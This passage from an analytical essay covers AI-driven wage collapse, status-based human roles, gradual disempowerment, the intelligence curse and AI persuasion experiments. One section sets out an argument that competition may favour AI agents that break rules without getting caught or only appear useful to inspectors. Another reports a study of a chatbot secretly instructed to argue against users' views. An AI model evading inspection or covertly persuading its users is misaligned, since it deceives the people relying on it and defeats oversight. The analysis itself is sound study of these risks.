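In this formula, wages fall if AI workers multiply much faster than factories, railways and other capital. If a is two thirds, a thousandfold increase in labour alone cuts wages by 90%. Wages also fall if labour and capital grow together while land stays fixed. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both only halves wages, and doubling the level of technology would cancel the loss.

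A crash within 20 years would therefore be more likely to come from a shortage of factories and equipment than of land. Barnett allows that AI might prevent such a shortage by speeding up construction and research. He is pessimistic about the long run because innovation has physical limits. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI workers pushes wages down.

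In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI workers remove that floor because they need only enough energy to run. Barnett thinks people could live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he does not predict mass starvation. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. Their company, Mechanize, sells automation and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Their prediction also leaves open whether people living on income other than wages would keep any power.

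Smith and Barnett agree about comparative advantage. Which of them is right depends on whether replicating an hour of human work with AI will keep costing more than an hour's share of a person's living expenses. It probably will if chips remain the main limit on AI, since their scarcity keeps AI time expensive without raising food prices. If land and energy become the limit, AI owners will compete with people for the land and energy they need to live. Companies can build more chip factories but can't create more land, so Smith's case is stronger for the next few decades and Barnett's for the distant future. Governments could change this by reserving land and energy for people.

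### The comparison with horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines replaced completely. *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who notes that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which employers would have kept the other horses, but it was too low to pay for the horses' feed.

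For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the Liverpool to Manchester railway cut the number of daily coaches from 29 to one between 1830 and 1833. But railways also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

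Engines that could replace horses at nearly everything came later, and spread slowly at first. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak. This history gives some support to the pattern in Korinek and Suh's model, in which machines raise the value of labour for a long time before they destroy that value. It also means we can't tell from two centuries of rising human wages what would happen once a machine could do every job.

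Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are in a better position than horses were, for three reasons. People can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People own the AI systems and may spend the proceeds on things that other people make. And AI is not a perfect substitute for human labour, because its advantage varies from task to task, while engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, also thinks the comparison depends almost entirely on assuming perfect substitution.

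The first two differences are real, though using technology helps workers only while a person with a machine is worth more than the machine alone. The third is less reassuring, because AI's advantage also varies between tasks in Restrepo's model. Workers move to the tasks that are most expensive for a computer to replicate, which raises the ceiling on their wages but does not remove it. To earn more than that, people need tasks that AI can't do at any affordable price, or customers who want a human to do the work.

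### The labour market in late 2026

The clearest evidence of what AI can do in paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators judge AI's work on freelance projects. Its 240 projects are worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, partly because of better software for running the agents. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 41.3%, so most of the rise since October 2025 came in the four months before that score.

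A client could not immediately replace 41% of its freelancers with that model, because more than half the projects would still fall short and someone would have to find out which. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tests consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. A designer, for instance, also spends time finding out what the client wants.

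American employment figures show no collapse. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year and prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

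Workers' share of gross domestic income, including pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times (December 2026), which put the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Fortune (December 2026) reported that the bank Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people employers ordinarily lay off each month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, though many of those jobs will end when construction finishes.

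Slow adoption of AI by businesses would explain these figures. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and firms usually need longer than that to reorganise their work. Low unemployment and few AI layoffs fit this explanation, and the weak hiring has other possible causes. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. One economist Rainey quotes thinks employers added few jobs because nearly everyone who wanted work already had it. The labour share can also fall without AI replacing anyone, for example when profits grow faster than pay.

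The same figures are consistent with early displacement. Companies can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, and people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Both economic models suggest that the labour share will fall as automation advances, although it also falls slightly in Korinek and Suh's harmless business-as-usual scenario. In their model, wages hold up well until shortly before they collapse.

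Comparing occupations would distinguish the two explanations better than national averages. If displacement has begun, hiring and pay should weaken first in jobs whose tasks AI already does cheaply, and weaken further as better models appear. If adoption is merely slow, those jobs should look much like others for now. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, which suggests that displacement has begun in a few occupations but is still too small to show in the national unemployment rate.

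## Roles that depend on being human

Better and cheaper machines directly threaten roles that people hold because of their skill. Roles that depend on status, such as voter or parent, are safer because greater skill does not qualify a machine to hold them. How much safer they are depends on why each role needs a human.

| Why the role needs a human | Examples | What a more skilled machine would still lack |
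|---|---|---|
| It expresses consent | Voter, juror | Membership of the community that has to live with the decision |
| Someone must answer for the result | Judge, military commander | The ability to take the blame |
| The relationship is the point | Parent, friend | A shared life with the other person |
| The human effort is the point | Athlete, performer | Human limits to overcome |

### Consent and the legitimacy of algorithms

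An election is partly a way of finding good policies, and a machine might find better ones. But it is also how people authorise those who govern them, and nobody can do that for them just by being more intelligent. Juries show how much power such a role can carry. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death. Although the lawyers in court knew more about the law, jurors often saved thieves from hanging by valuing the goods at 39 shillings.

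In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on bills for them. If the agents predicted every citizen's vote perfectly, the results would match those of a referendum in which everybody voted. But citizens might never learn how their agents had voted. Elected representatives also vote without asking their constituents, but voters can follow at least some of what they do and vote them out. An agent that its owner could question and overrule would be closer to a representative than to a replacement for the voter.

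In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even when the decisions are good. He holds that a public decision process is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it to some degree. Heavy reliance on algorithms that people cannot follow reduces both participation and understanding. Danaher builds on David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise, which is that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to command them.

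Danaher considers two remedies and doubts both. Governments could keep algorithms out of decision-making, but they would lose the better decisions algorithms make. They could instead help people keep up, through human review or technology that improves understanding, but reviewers may also be unable to follow the system. Superintelligence would make this second remedy even harder, since publishing a program's code does little to help a reader who cannot follow its reasoning.

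One reply is that results are what justify a government. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that this is true even of democracy, and some supporters of a handover take the view much further. Another is that being able to challenge decisions matters more than understanding them. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that power over people is not domination if they can effectively contest it. Most people cannot follow a central bank's models, but few think its interest rates illegitimate for that reason.

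These replies work well for single decisions, but less well for a whole tax system designed by a superintelligent AI. A woman whose benefit claim fails because the system has the wrong figure for her income needs a hearing and a correction, not an explanation of statistics. To contest the tax system, citizens would have to show that a different one would be better, and perhaps only another AI could check that. Somebody would also have to decide which results count as good. The central bank is a poor comparison here, because independent economists can follow its reasoning and parliament can change its instructions.

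Danaher's demand for understanding is therefore too strong if it means that every citizen must understand every decision. But the ability to contest decisions cannot fully replace understanding, because a challenge achieves little unless someone the challengers trust can assess the answer.

### Answering for a decision

In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors. Members of their staff had used AI to draft the orders, and both judges explained that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. A senator had demanded an explanation from the judges because a judge is responsible for an order no matter who or what drafted it.

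The case is more difficult when the AI's errors are removed. Suppose an AI writes better rulings than any judge, and a judge signs all of them. If she reads each one, can explain it to the losing side and sometimes changes it, she is still judging. If she signs 60 a day because the drafts have always been sound, the parties have someone to complain about, but no person has decided their case. Punishing her for a mistake she could not have found would be unfair and would not improve the next ruling. The same is true of a commander who approves targets faster than anyone could assess them. Making a person answer for a decision is worthwhile only if they have effective control over it, and exercising that control takes time that the AI was supposed to save.

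Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues more ambitiously that machines should be kept out of such posts because only beings that feel the consequences of their actions are fit to lead. A machine has no central nervous system and so, in Stewart's view, cannot feel pain, fear or love. It would be kind only as a strategy, which it might drop as soon as a calculation favoured something else. Stewart concedes that if AI becomes better at almost everything, and people have governed badly, clinging to leadership can look selfish.

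This argument supports less than Stewart claims. Many rulers who could feel pain have been cruel, and a judge does not feel the prisoner's sentence. Whether an AI would keep to its principles depends on its design and training, so its lack of a body does not settle the question. The argument does support a narrower point, that people who will suffer from a bad decision have a claim to a say in it that an unaffected expert lacks. This is a better reason to keep humans as voters and jurors than as judges and commanders.

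### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to giving a machine a high office. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet member. It would manage and award all public tenders and rid them of corruption, according to The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025). Because a program has no use for bribes, it looked better qualified in this respect than any human candidate. A week later, the German broadcaster DW reported, the avatar appeared on screens in parliament and said "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function", which implies that a minister's post depends only on skill.

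There is little sign that Diella ever performed the function. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. (The actor Anila Bisha brought the court case. She says she licensed her face and voice for the website and never agreed to become a minister.) IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the plan was for Diella to help evaluate tenders "eventually", and that the government had not fully explained how.

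In the investigation, prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reported that the tenders did not include Diella's own development and that no one had been indicted. Even so, the case is a reminder that an incorruptible program would leave much power with the people who choose its criteria, supply its data and can switch it off.

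Rama continued to defend the project at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where he presented Diella as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to *Rama* (2026), a report in the newspaper Zëri.

Meanwhile 39 opposition members of parliament had asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that the appointment was based on. They argued that the decrees created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported. But the judges held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability.

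In its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court explained why it would not review the decrees. The disputed wording affected only the prime minister and set no general rule. The members of parliament were not a party to a conflict between state bodies. There was also no actual office-holder whose appointment the court could examine.

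The full judgment followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court found that the virtual minister is a program without legal capacity, used as a tool to process procurement data. It is neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may hold office do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

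The opposition lost, in effect, because the office it objected to did not exist in law. Diella kept the title without the powers, which stayed with Rama. Under this reasoning, skill clearly does not qualify a machine for office. But the rules on eligibility and incompatible positions that bind a human minister would not apply to a program that really did evaluate tenders, and the public would have to rely on the prime minister to answer for it.

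### Friends, parents and AI companions

A child whose father reads stories badly does not want a better reader to take his place. People value parents and friends as particular individuals, so someone else cannot replace them just by being more skilled.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) explain why an AI companion would be a poor substitute for a friend, assuming current and near-future systems feel nothing. A friend has limited attention and chooses to give you some of it, while a program can attend to huge numbers of people at once. Its apparent care also depends on the company that runs it. After an update, the companion app Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances, and some users said the change had harmed them.

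A person may know all this and still prefer the program. After a divorce, a man might stop calling his oldest friend and talk every evening to an AI companion that is never tired or bored. Although real friendship needs a human, the friend has still lost his place. Earp and colleagues allow that such a companion could do lonely people more good than harm and give them a safe place to practise talking to others. They also warn that its constant patience and availability may make human friends seem inadequate.

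The role of friend lasts only as long as people want each other's company, since no law obliges anyone to keep their friends. The role of parent is more secure because the law gives parents authority over their children, but a parent could still leave most of the conversation with a child to a machine. Friends and parents also shape what people believe and how they vote. When a program takes over their conversations, some of that influence passes to the company that decides how the program behaves.

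### Chess as a sport

Machines surpassed the best human chess players about two decades ago, and human chess has flourished since. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a $2.5 million prize fund. Programs play each other at a far higher standard, but their tournaments attract a much smaller audience because spectators mostly want to see what a person can do under pressure.

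Chess tournaments can disqualify a player for using a computer to find better moves. The grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone during a tournament in Strasbourg in 2019, and the international chess federation took away his title and banned him for six years.

But the protection covers only the contest itself. Chess champions once depended on other strong players to analyse their openings, and programs now do most of that analysis. Performers are safe only where the audience cares who is performing. Cinemas employed thousands of musicians to accompany silent films, and dismissed most of them when recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s, because people had come to see the film. A concert audience might have objected to losing the musicians. Human effort can therefore preserve roles for people whom others want to watch, but few people have such roles, even in chess.

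### AI as subordinate and as superior

People who keep these roles will still work with AI systems and need to know what place to give those systems. Earp and colleagues start from the norms of human relationships. In their model, relationships serve four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. People judge conduct by which of these functions belong in the relationship. Under hierarchy, the function that bears most directly on authority, it is proper for a boss to give an assistant orders, but not the reverse.

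An AI subordinate seems to pose a problem only when someone gives it a bad order. A human clerk told to destroy evidence ought to follow their conscience, refuse, and take responsibility for refusing. Earp and colleagues point out that an AI may lack the moral agency to do this, although developers could make it reject orders that conflict with certain principles. That would be useful, but it would also move some authority from the person giving the orders to the company that chose the principles.

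An AI boss might be more consistent and impartial than a human one. But Earp and colleagues doubt that it could have full or legitimate authority over people, if authority requires the ability to take moral responsibility. They think people may treat it as an authority anyway because of its greater knowledge.

Their comparison between AI and a nanny suggests a middle position. A nanny can send a child to bed, within limits set by the parents, who employ her and can dismiss her. An AI that dispatches ambulances could direct the crews on similar terms, with a health official who sets the rules and answers for them. Earp and colleagues also stress the worry that a company may care about its users only as long as they are profitable, whereas good parents care about the child for the child's own sake.

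So an AI can properly hold delegated authority over a task, as long as an accountable person can take it back. An AI superior for which no person is accountable would be much harder to justify. But these norms can change. Patients once deferred to doctors far more than they do now, and Earp and colleagues cite evidence that children accept robots as social partners more readily than adults do. A generation that grew up with AI advisers might see nothing wrong with AI judges, and its legislature could create them.

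### The monarch's signature

A human can also keep a role after it has lost its power. In Britain a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834. Parliament did not have to abolish these powers, because ministers came to control the money, the information and the advice, and monarchs learned to agree. In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot placed the monarchy among the "dignified" parts of the constitution, which win people's loyalty, rather than the "efficient" parts, which govern.

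Judges, commanders and voters could also keep their roles but lose their power, by signing, ordering and voting as their AI advisers recommend. This is a serious objection to relying on status-based roles, because it applies even if no machine ever holds one.

A person's refusal to perform a role can show whether the role carries real power or is only ceremonial. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law permitting abortion. The government declared him unable to reign, ministers approved the law without him, and parliament restored him to the throne a day or so later. But a power that looks ceremonial can revive if other people still obey it. In 1975 Australia's governor-general, who represents the monarch and normally acts on ministers' advice, dismissed the elected prime minister, Gough Whitlam. The dismissal held because officials and politicians accepted it.

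Voters are in a stronger position than King Baudouin, because a government cannot easily declare millions of people unfit for a day, as his did with him. Monarchs also gave way to politicians who the public thought had a better right to rule, and an AI has no such claim unless people grant it one. But voters might rarely find a reason to refuse if they learned from AI systems how well the country was doing and what the alternatives were.

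By this test, voters and jurors hold real social power, because an election can remove a government and a jury's acquittal stands. Judges and commanders hold it as long as they can form their own views and others will carry out their orders. Parents and friends have more diffuse power because they influence what people believe and value, and they can lose it without any change in the law. Athletes and performers may well keep their roles longest, but they have little social power, since a chess champion who refuses to play affects little beyond the tournament.

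The most secure roles are therefore often the least powerful. Hardly anyone would gain by replacing a chess champion with a program, but a government with a long queue of court cases could save a great deal by having a program write the judgments.

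## How losing roles could mean losing power

Charles I ruled England without a parliament for eleven years, and recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. The parliament that met that November made him give up taxes it had not approved and accept regular parliaments. A king with a large enough gold mine could have kept ruling without parliament. The supersession argument's fourth premise, that power follows the role, depends on how much of people's influence comes from someone powerful needing what they provide.

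### The case for gradual disempowerment

*Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that much of people's influence today depends on the roles they fill. People steer large institutions partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to run. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated even between elections. Companies need workers and customers, and newspapers and film studios need writers and audiences.

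The second premise is that AI removes this need. For that to happen, AI has to replace people's thinking as well as their labour across most of the economy, the state and culture. It does not have to be hostile. An institution that replaces its staff also loses a check on its conduct. A tax office full of human clerks finds it hard to persecute the government's critics in secret, because one clerk may refuse and another may talk to a journalist. Software does neither unless its developers designed it to.

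Institutions that keep people in their roles then lose out to competitors that don't, which is also an assumption of the supersession argument. If one shipping company lets AI adjust its prices every minute and its rival waits for a weekly committee meeting, the rival loses customers, even if everyone involved would prefer to have the committee set prices.

Finally, losses in one area cause losses in the others. Workers without pay can no longer fund unions and parties, so politicians hear more from AI companies and pass laws that speed up the replacement of workers. People who get most of their news and conversation from AI systems may come to see these changes as normal. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could worsen faults that institutions already have, for example by making a media company better at capturing attention in ways that harm its audience.

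Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe. This is the hardest step to establish, because the four premises describe a gradual loss that people could stop partway if they noticed it and still had the skills, money and force to do so.

### From taxes to representation

A hypothetical government raises $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion comes from taxes on wages, $25 billion from sales taxes and $15 billion from taxes on company profits. If half the workers went on strike for a month, the government would lose $2.5 billion in wage taxes alone, and trains, hospitals and factories would stop, so ministers would have good reason to negotiate.

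Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. Taxes on wages bring in $5 billion and sales taxes $15 billion, while three AI companies together pay the other $80 billion. The same strike would now cost about $0.2 billion and stop very little, but each company could threaten to take away about $27 billion.

The government therefore shifts spending from universities, which mostly train people for jobs that no longer exist, to the power stations and data centres that protect its revenue. Then a party proposes a higher tax on the AI companies to pay every citizen an income. The companies forecast that the tax would drive investment abroad. The finance ministry has no human economists able to check the forecast, and it rents its own AI system from one of the three companies. Ministers drop the plan. The country still holds free elections, but voters have less influence over policy than they used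 to.

The last step is the weakest. People can still vote, and a determined government could refuse to give in when companies threaten to leave, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to move. The government could also seize the data centre or build its own. A change in who pays the taxes takes away one source of voters' leverage, but they lose power only if the vote has been weakened as well, for example because they no longer know whom to believe.

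### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues describe how whole systems drift, while Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look more closely at the motives of those in charge. In their account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. Drago and Laine name the result after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because the state's income comes from those resources.

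They expect the AI version to be stronger. A dictator with oil still needs people to staff the army and the ministries, but AI and robots could eventually do that work too. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries.

Their account also shows how a role can disappear even when people still want a human in it. Most parents might insist on a human teacher, but if educated citizens no longer bring the state any return, it has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them either. Protection by status therefore also depends on someone being able to pay for the role.

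Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if ordinary countries' governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. However, the same figures would appear if voters had successfully made AI companies pay for public services.

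On this account, power passes first to a small number of people who own or govern the AI. Drago and Laine think this shift could go further inside companies. Firms would stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss the layers above them one at a time, until some boards replaced even the chief executive with AI. They call this last stage their most speculative. Such a board would still own the company but might understand very little of what the company did.

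### Selection among AI systems

If people hand over decisions to AI systems, the character of those systems matters a great deal. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would shape that character more than designers' intentions would. Natural selection operates, with or without genes, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, because companies customise them differently, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

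Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they have any intentions. In his example, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught. The latter agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more.

Even a small advantage can be enough for dishonest agents to become the majority. Suppose that 1% of business agents cut corners in this way, and that companies copy them 10% more often than honest agents in each round of upgrades. After 48 rounds they would make up about half of all agents, and after another 24 about nine in ten, even though no company wanted a dishonest industry. But a modest penalty could prevent this. If inspectors found and shut down just over 9% of the dishonest agents in each round, their share would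 stop growing.

People can also select on purpose. Dogs are far friendlier than the wolves they descend from because, for thousands of years, people kept the ones they liked. Companies want obedient software and would drop an agent that cheated them. But Hendrycks points out that a system that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful. His argument is therefore strongest where buyers and inspectors cannot tell the two apart, which becomes more likely as the systems outdo the people judging them. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could remove the competition that drives selection.

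### Whether people have power because they are useful

All three accounts assume that people have influence largely because powerful organisations need them. History supports a narrower claim.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more men the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could break a promise to help the poor once the unrest ended. The vote was more credible because it gave people a say in later decisions. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's reform of 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". War also helped extend the vote. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

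People gain influence when they can withhold something the powerful need, or can credibly threaten them. Being useful is not enough on its own. Enslaved people in the American South grew the cotton that made up about half of the country's exports before the Civil War, but they had no political rights, because their owners could force them to work.

AI could weaken people's leverage over those in power. A strike matters less when machines do the work, and a revolt is harder when the police and the army are machines. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in December 1989 on the day the army changed sides. Automated forces would change sides only if someone with access to their controls changed sides.

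Oil states are a test of what happens when a government stops needing its people's money. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. One of his explanations is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, so its citizens demand less of a say. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that many oil states had been dictatorships before anyone found oil there. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship.

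Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014. They found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely, but only from about the end of the 1970s, after governments had taken control of oil income that used to go to foreign companies. This plausibly reconciles the conflicting findings, and it fits the tax argument, because the state itself now had the money. The lesson is limited, though, because the evidence is mainly that oil helps existing dictators survive. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

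People can also live well without power. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of just over $8,000 a person. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, and his subjects got hospitals and schools but no means of removing him.

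Pensioners can have political influence without working. In July 2024 the British government withdrew a winter fuel payment from about ten million of them. In June 2025, after months of protest and bad local election results, it announced that about nine million would get the payment after all. The pensioners could not strike, but politicians knew that they vote in large numbers.

Pensioners are in a different position from a whole population without work. They live among workers whose taxes pay for their pensions, and who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. Their case is good evidence that voting can protect people who do not work while the state still needs other people's labour, but no country has yet tested whether it would protect people if the state needed nobody's labour.

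### Owning the machines

People might keep their influence as owners instead. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that humans could live on their investments in an economy run by machines, much as retired people do now. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he recommends relying on shared laws more than on machines that share our values. Machines that trade with each other would need secure property and enforceable contracts, and seizing human property would weaken the rules that protect their own.

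One strength of Hanson's argument is that it doesn't depend on machines caring about people. But a group can keep its own property secure while taking someone else's. The United States repeatedly broke treaties that guaranteed land to Native American nations, and this didn't make settlers' titles to that land less secure. Hanson's argument is stronger if human and machine property are so entangled, in the same companies and under the same courts, that nobody can attack one without damaging the other.

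Most people also own too little to live on without working. A government could correct this by taking a stake in AI companies for all its citizens, as Norway does with its oil fund, but it would probably have to act while voters still had enough leverage to insist on it.

Even universal ownership would not guarantee control. If AI systems run a firm, write its accounts and advise shareholders how to vote, the shareholders may have only nominal control. People's share of capital could also shrink slowly without anyone taking their property. Suppose that all capital earns 5% a year after inflation, that people own 99% of it, and that the law allows AI systems to own the other 1%. People spend 3% of their capital each year and reinvest the rest of their return, while the AI systems reinvest everything. After about 160 years, the AI systems own half of all capital. People are by then more than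 20 times richer than at the start and can do much more for themselves, but they have much less say in what the economy does. A law against AI systems owning property would prevent this kind of loss.

### Votes and persuasion

Elections, courts and constitutions would also outlast paid work, since no law makes the vote depend on having a job. They give people a way to win back what they have lost, as the British pensioners did. But voters can use them well only if they can form their own views, and by 2026 AI had become very good at changing people's views.

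*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Discussions in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with participants who chatted about something unrelated.

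| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was measurably better than the AI.

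The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

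In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and one with a professional fundraiser by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

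*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found AI more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, based on tests of seven models on 19,145 people.

These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them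 had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which would have been about 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy and is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points in a vote.

The chatbot had little effect on people's views, partly because it mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage talk about the economy, but 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to influence never saw a mention. People who did see the arguments also changed little. Users rated the secretly instructed chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

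The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while some users had last seen a hidden argument weeks before. Among users whose chats had given the model a chance to raise the subject in the final 24 hours, the hidden arguments had a larger effect, about 0.1, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The secret instructions were also deliberately mild, and a company could go further by training a model to persuade.

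In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking outside the laboratory. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are changing minds on a large scale. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also doubts that the ability to persuade will easily become influence, and separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a voter loses nothing when an AI convinces them with true and relevant facts, although a voter who cannot tell true claims from false ones has not really inspected the reasons.

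The evidence therefore counts against the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, in which people might come, over decades, to ask AI openly for political advice and trust the answers. Asking for such advice was still rare in 2026. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models in late September concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. If the practice spread, the open conversation would be the better guide to its effects. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the models could then gain influence, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.

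### Warnings from aligned AI

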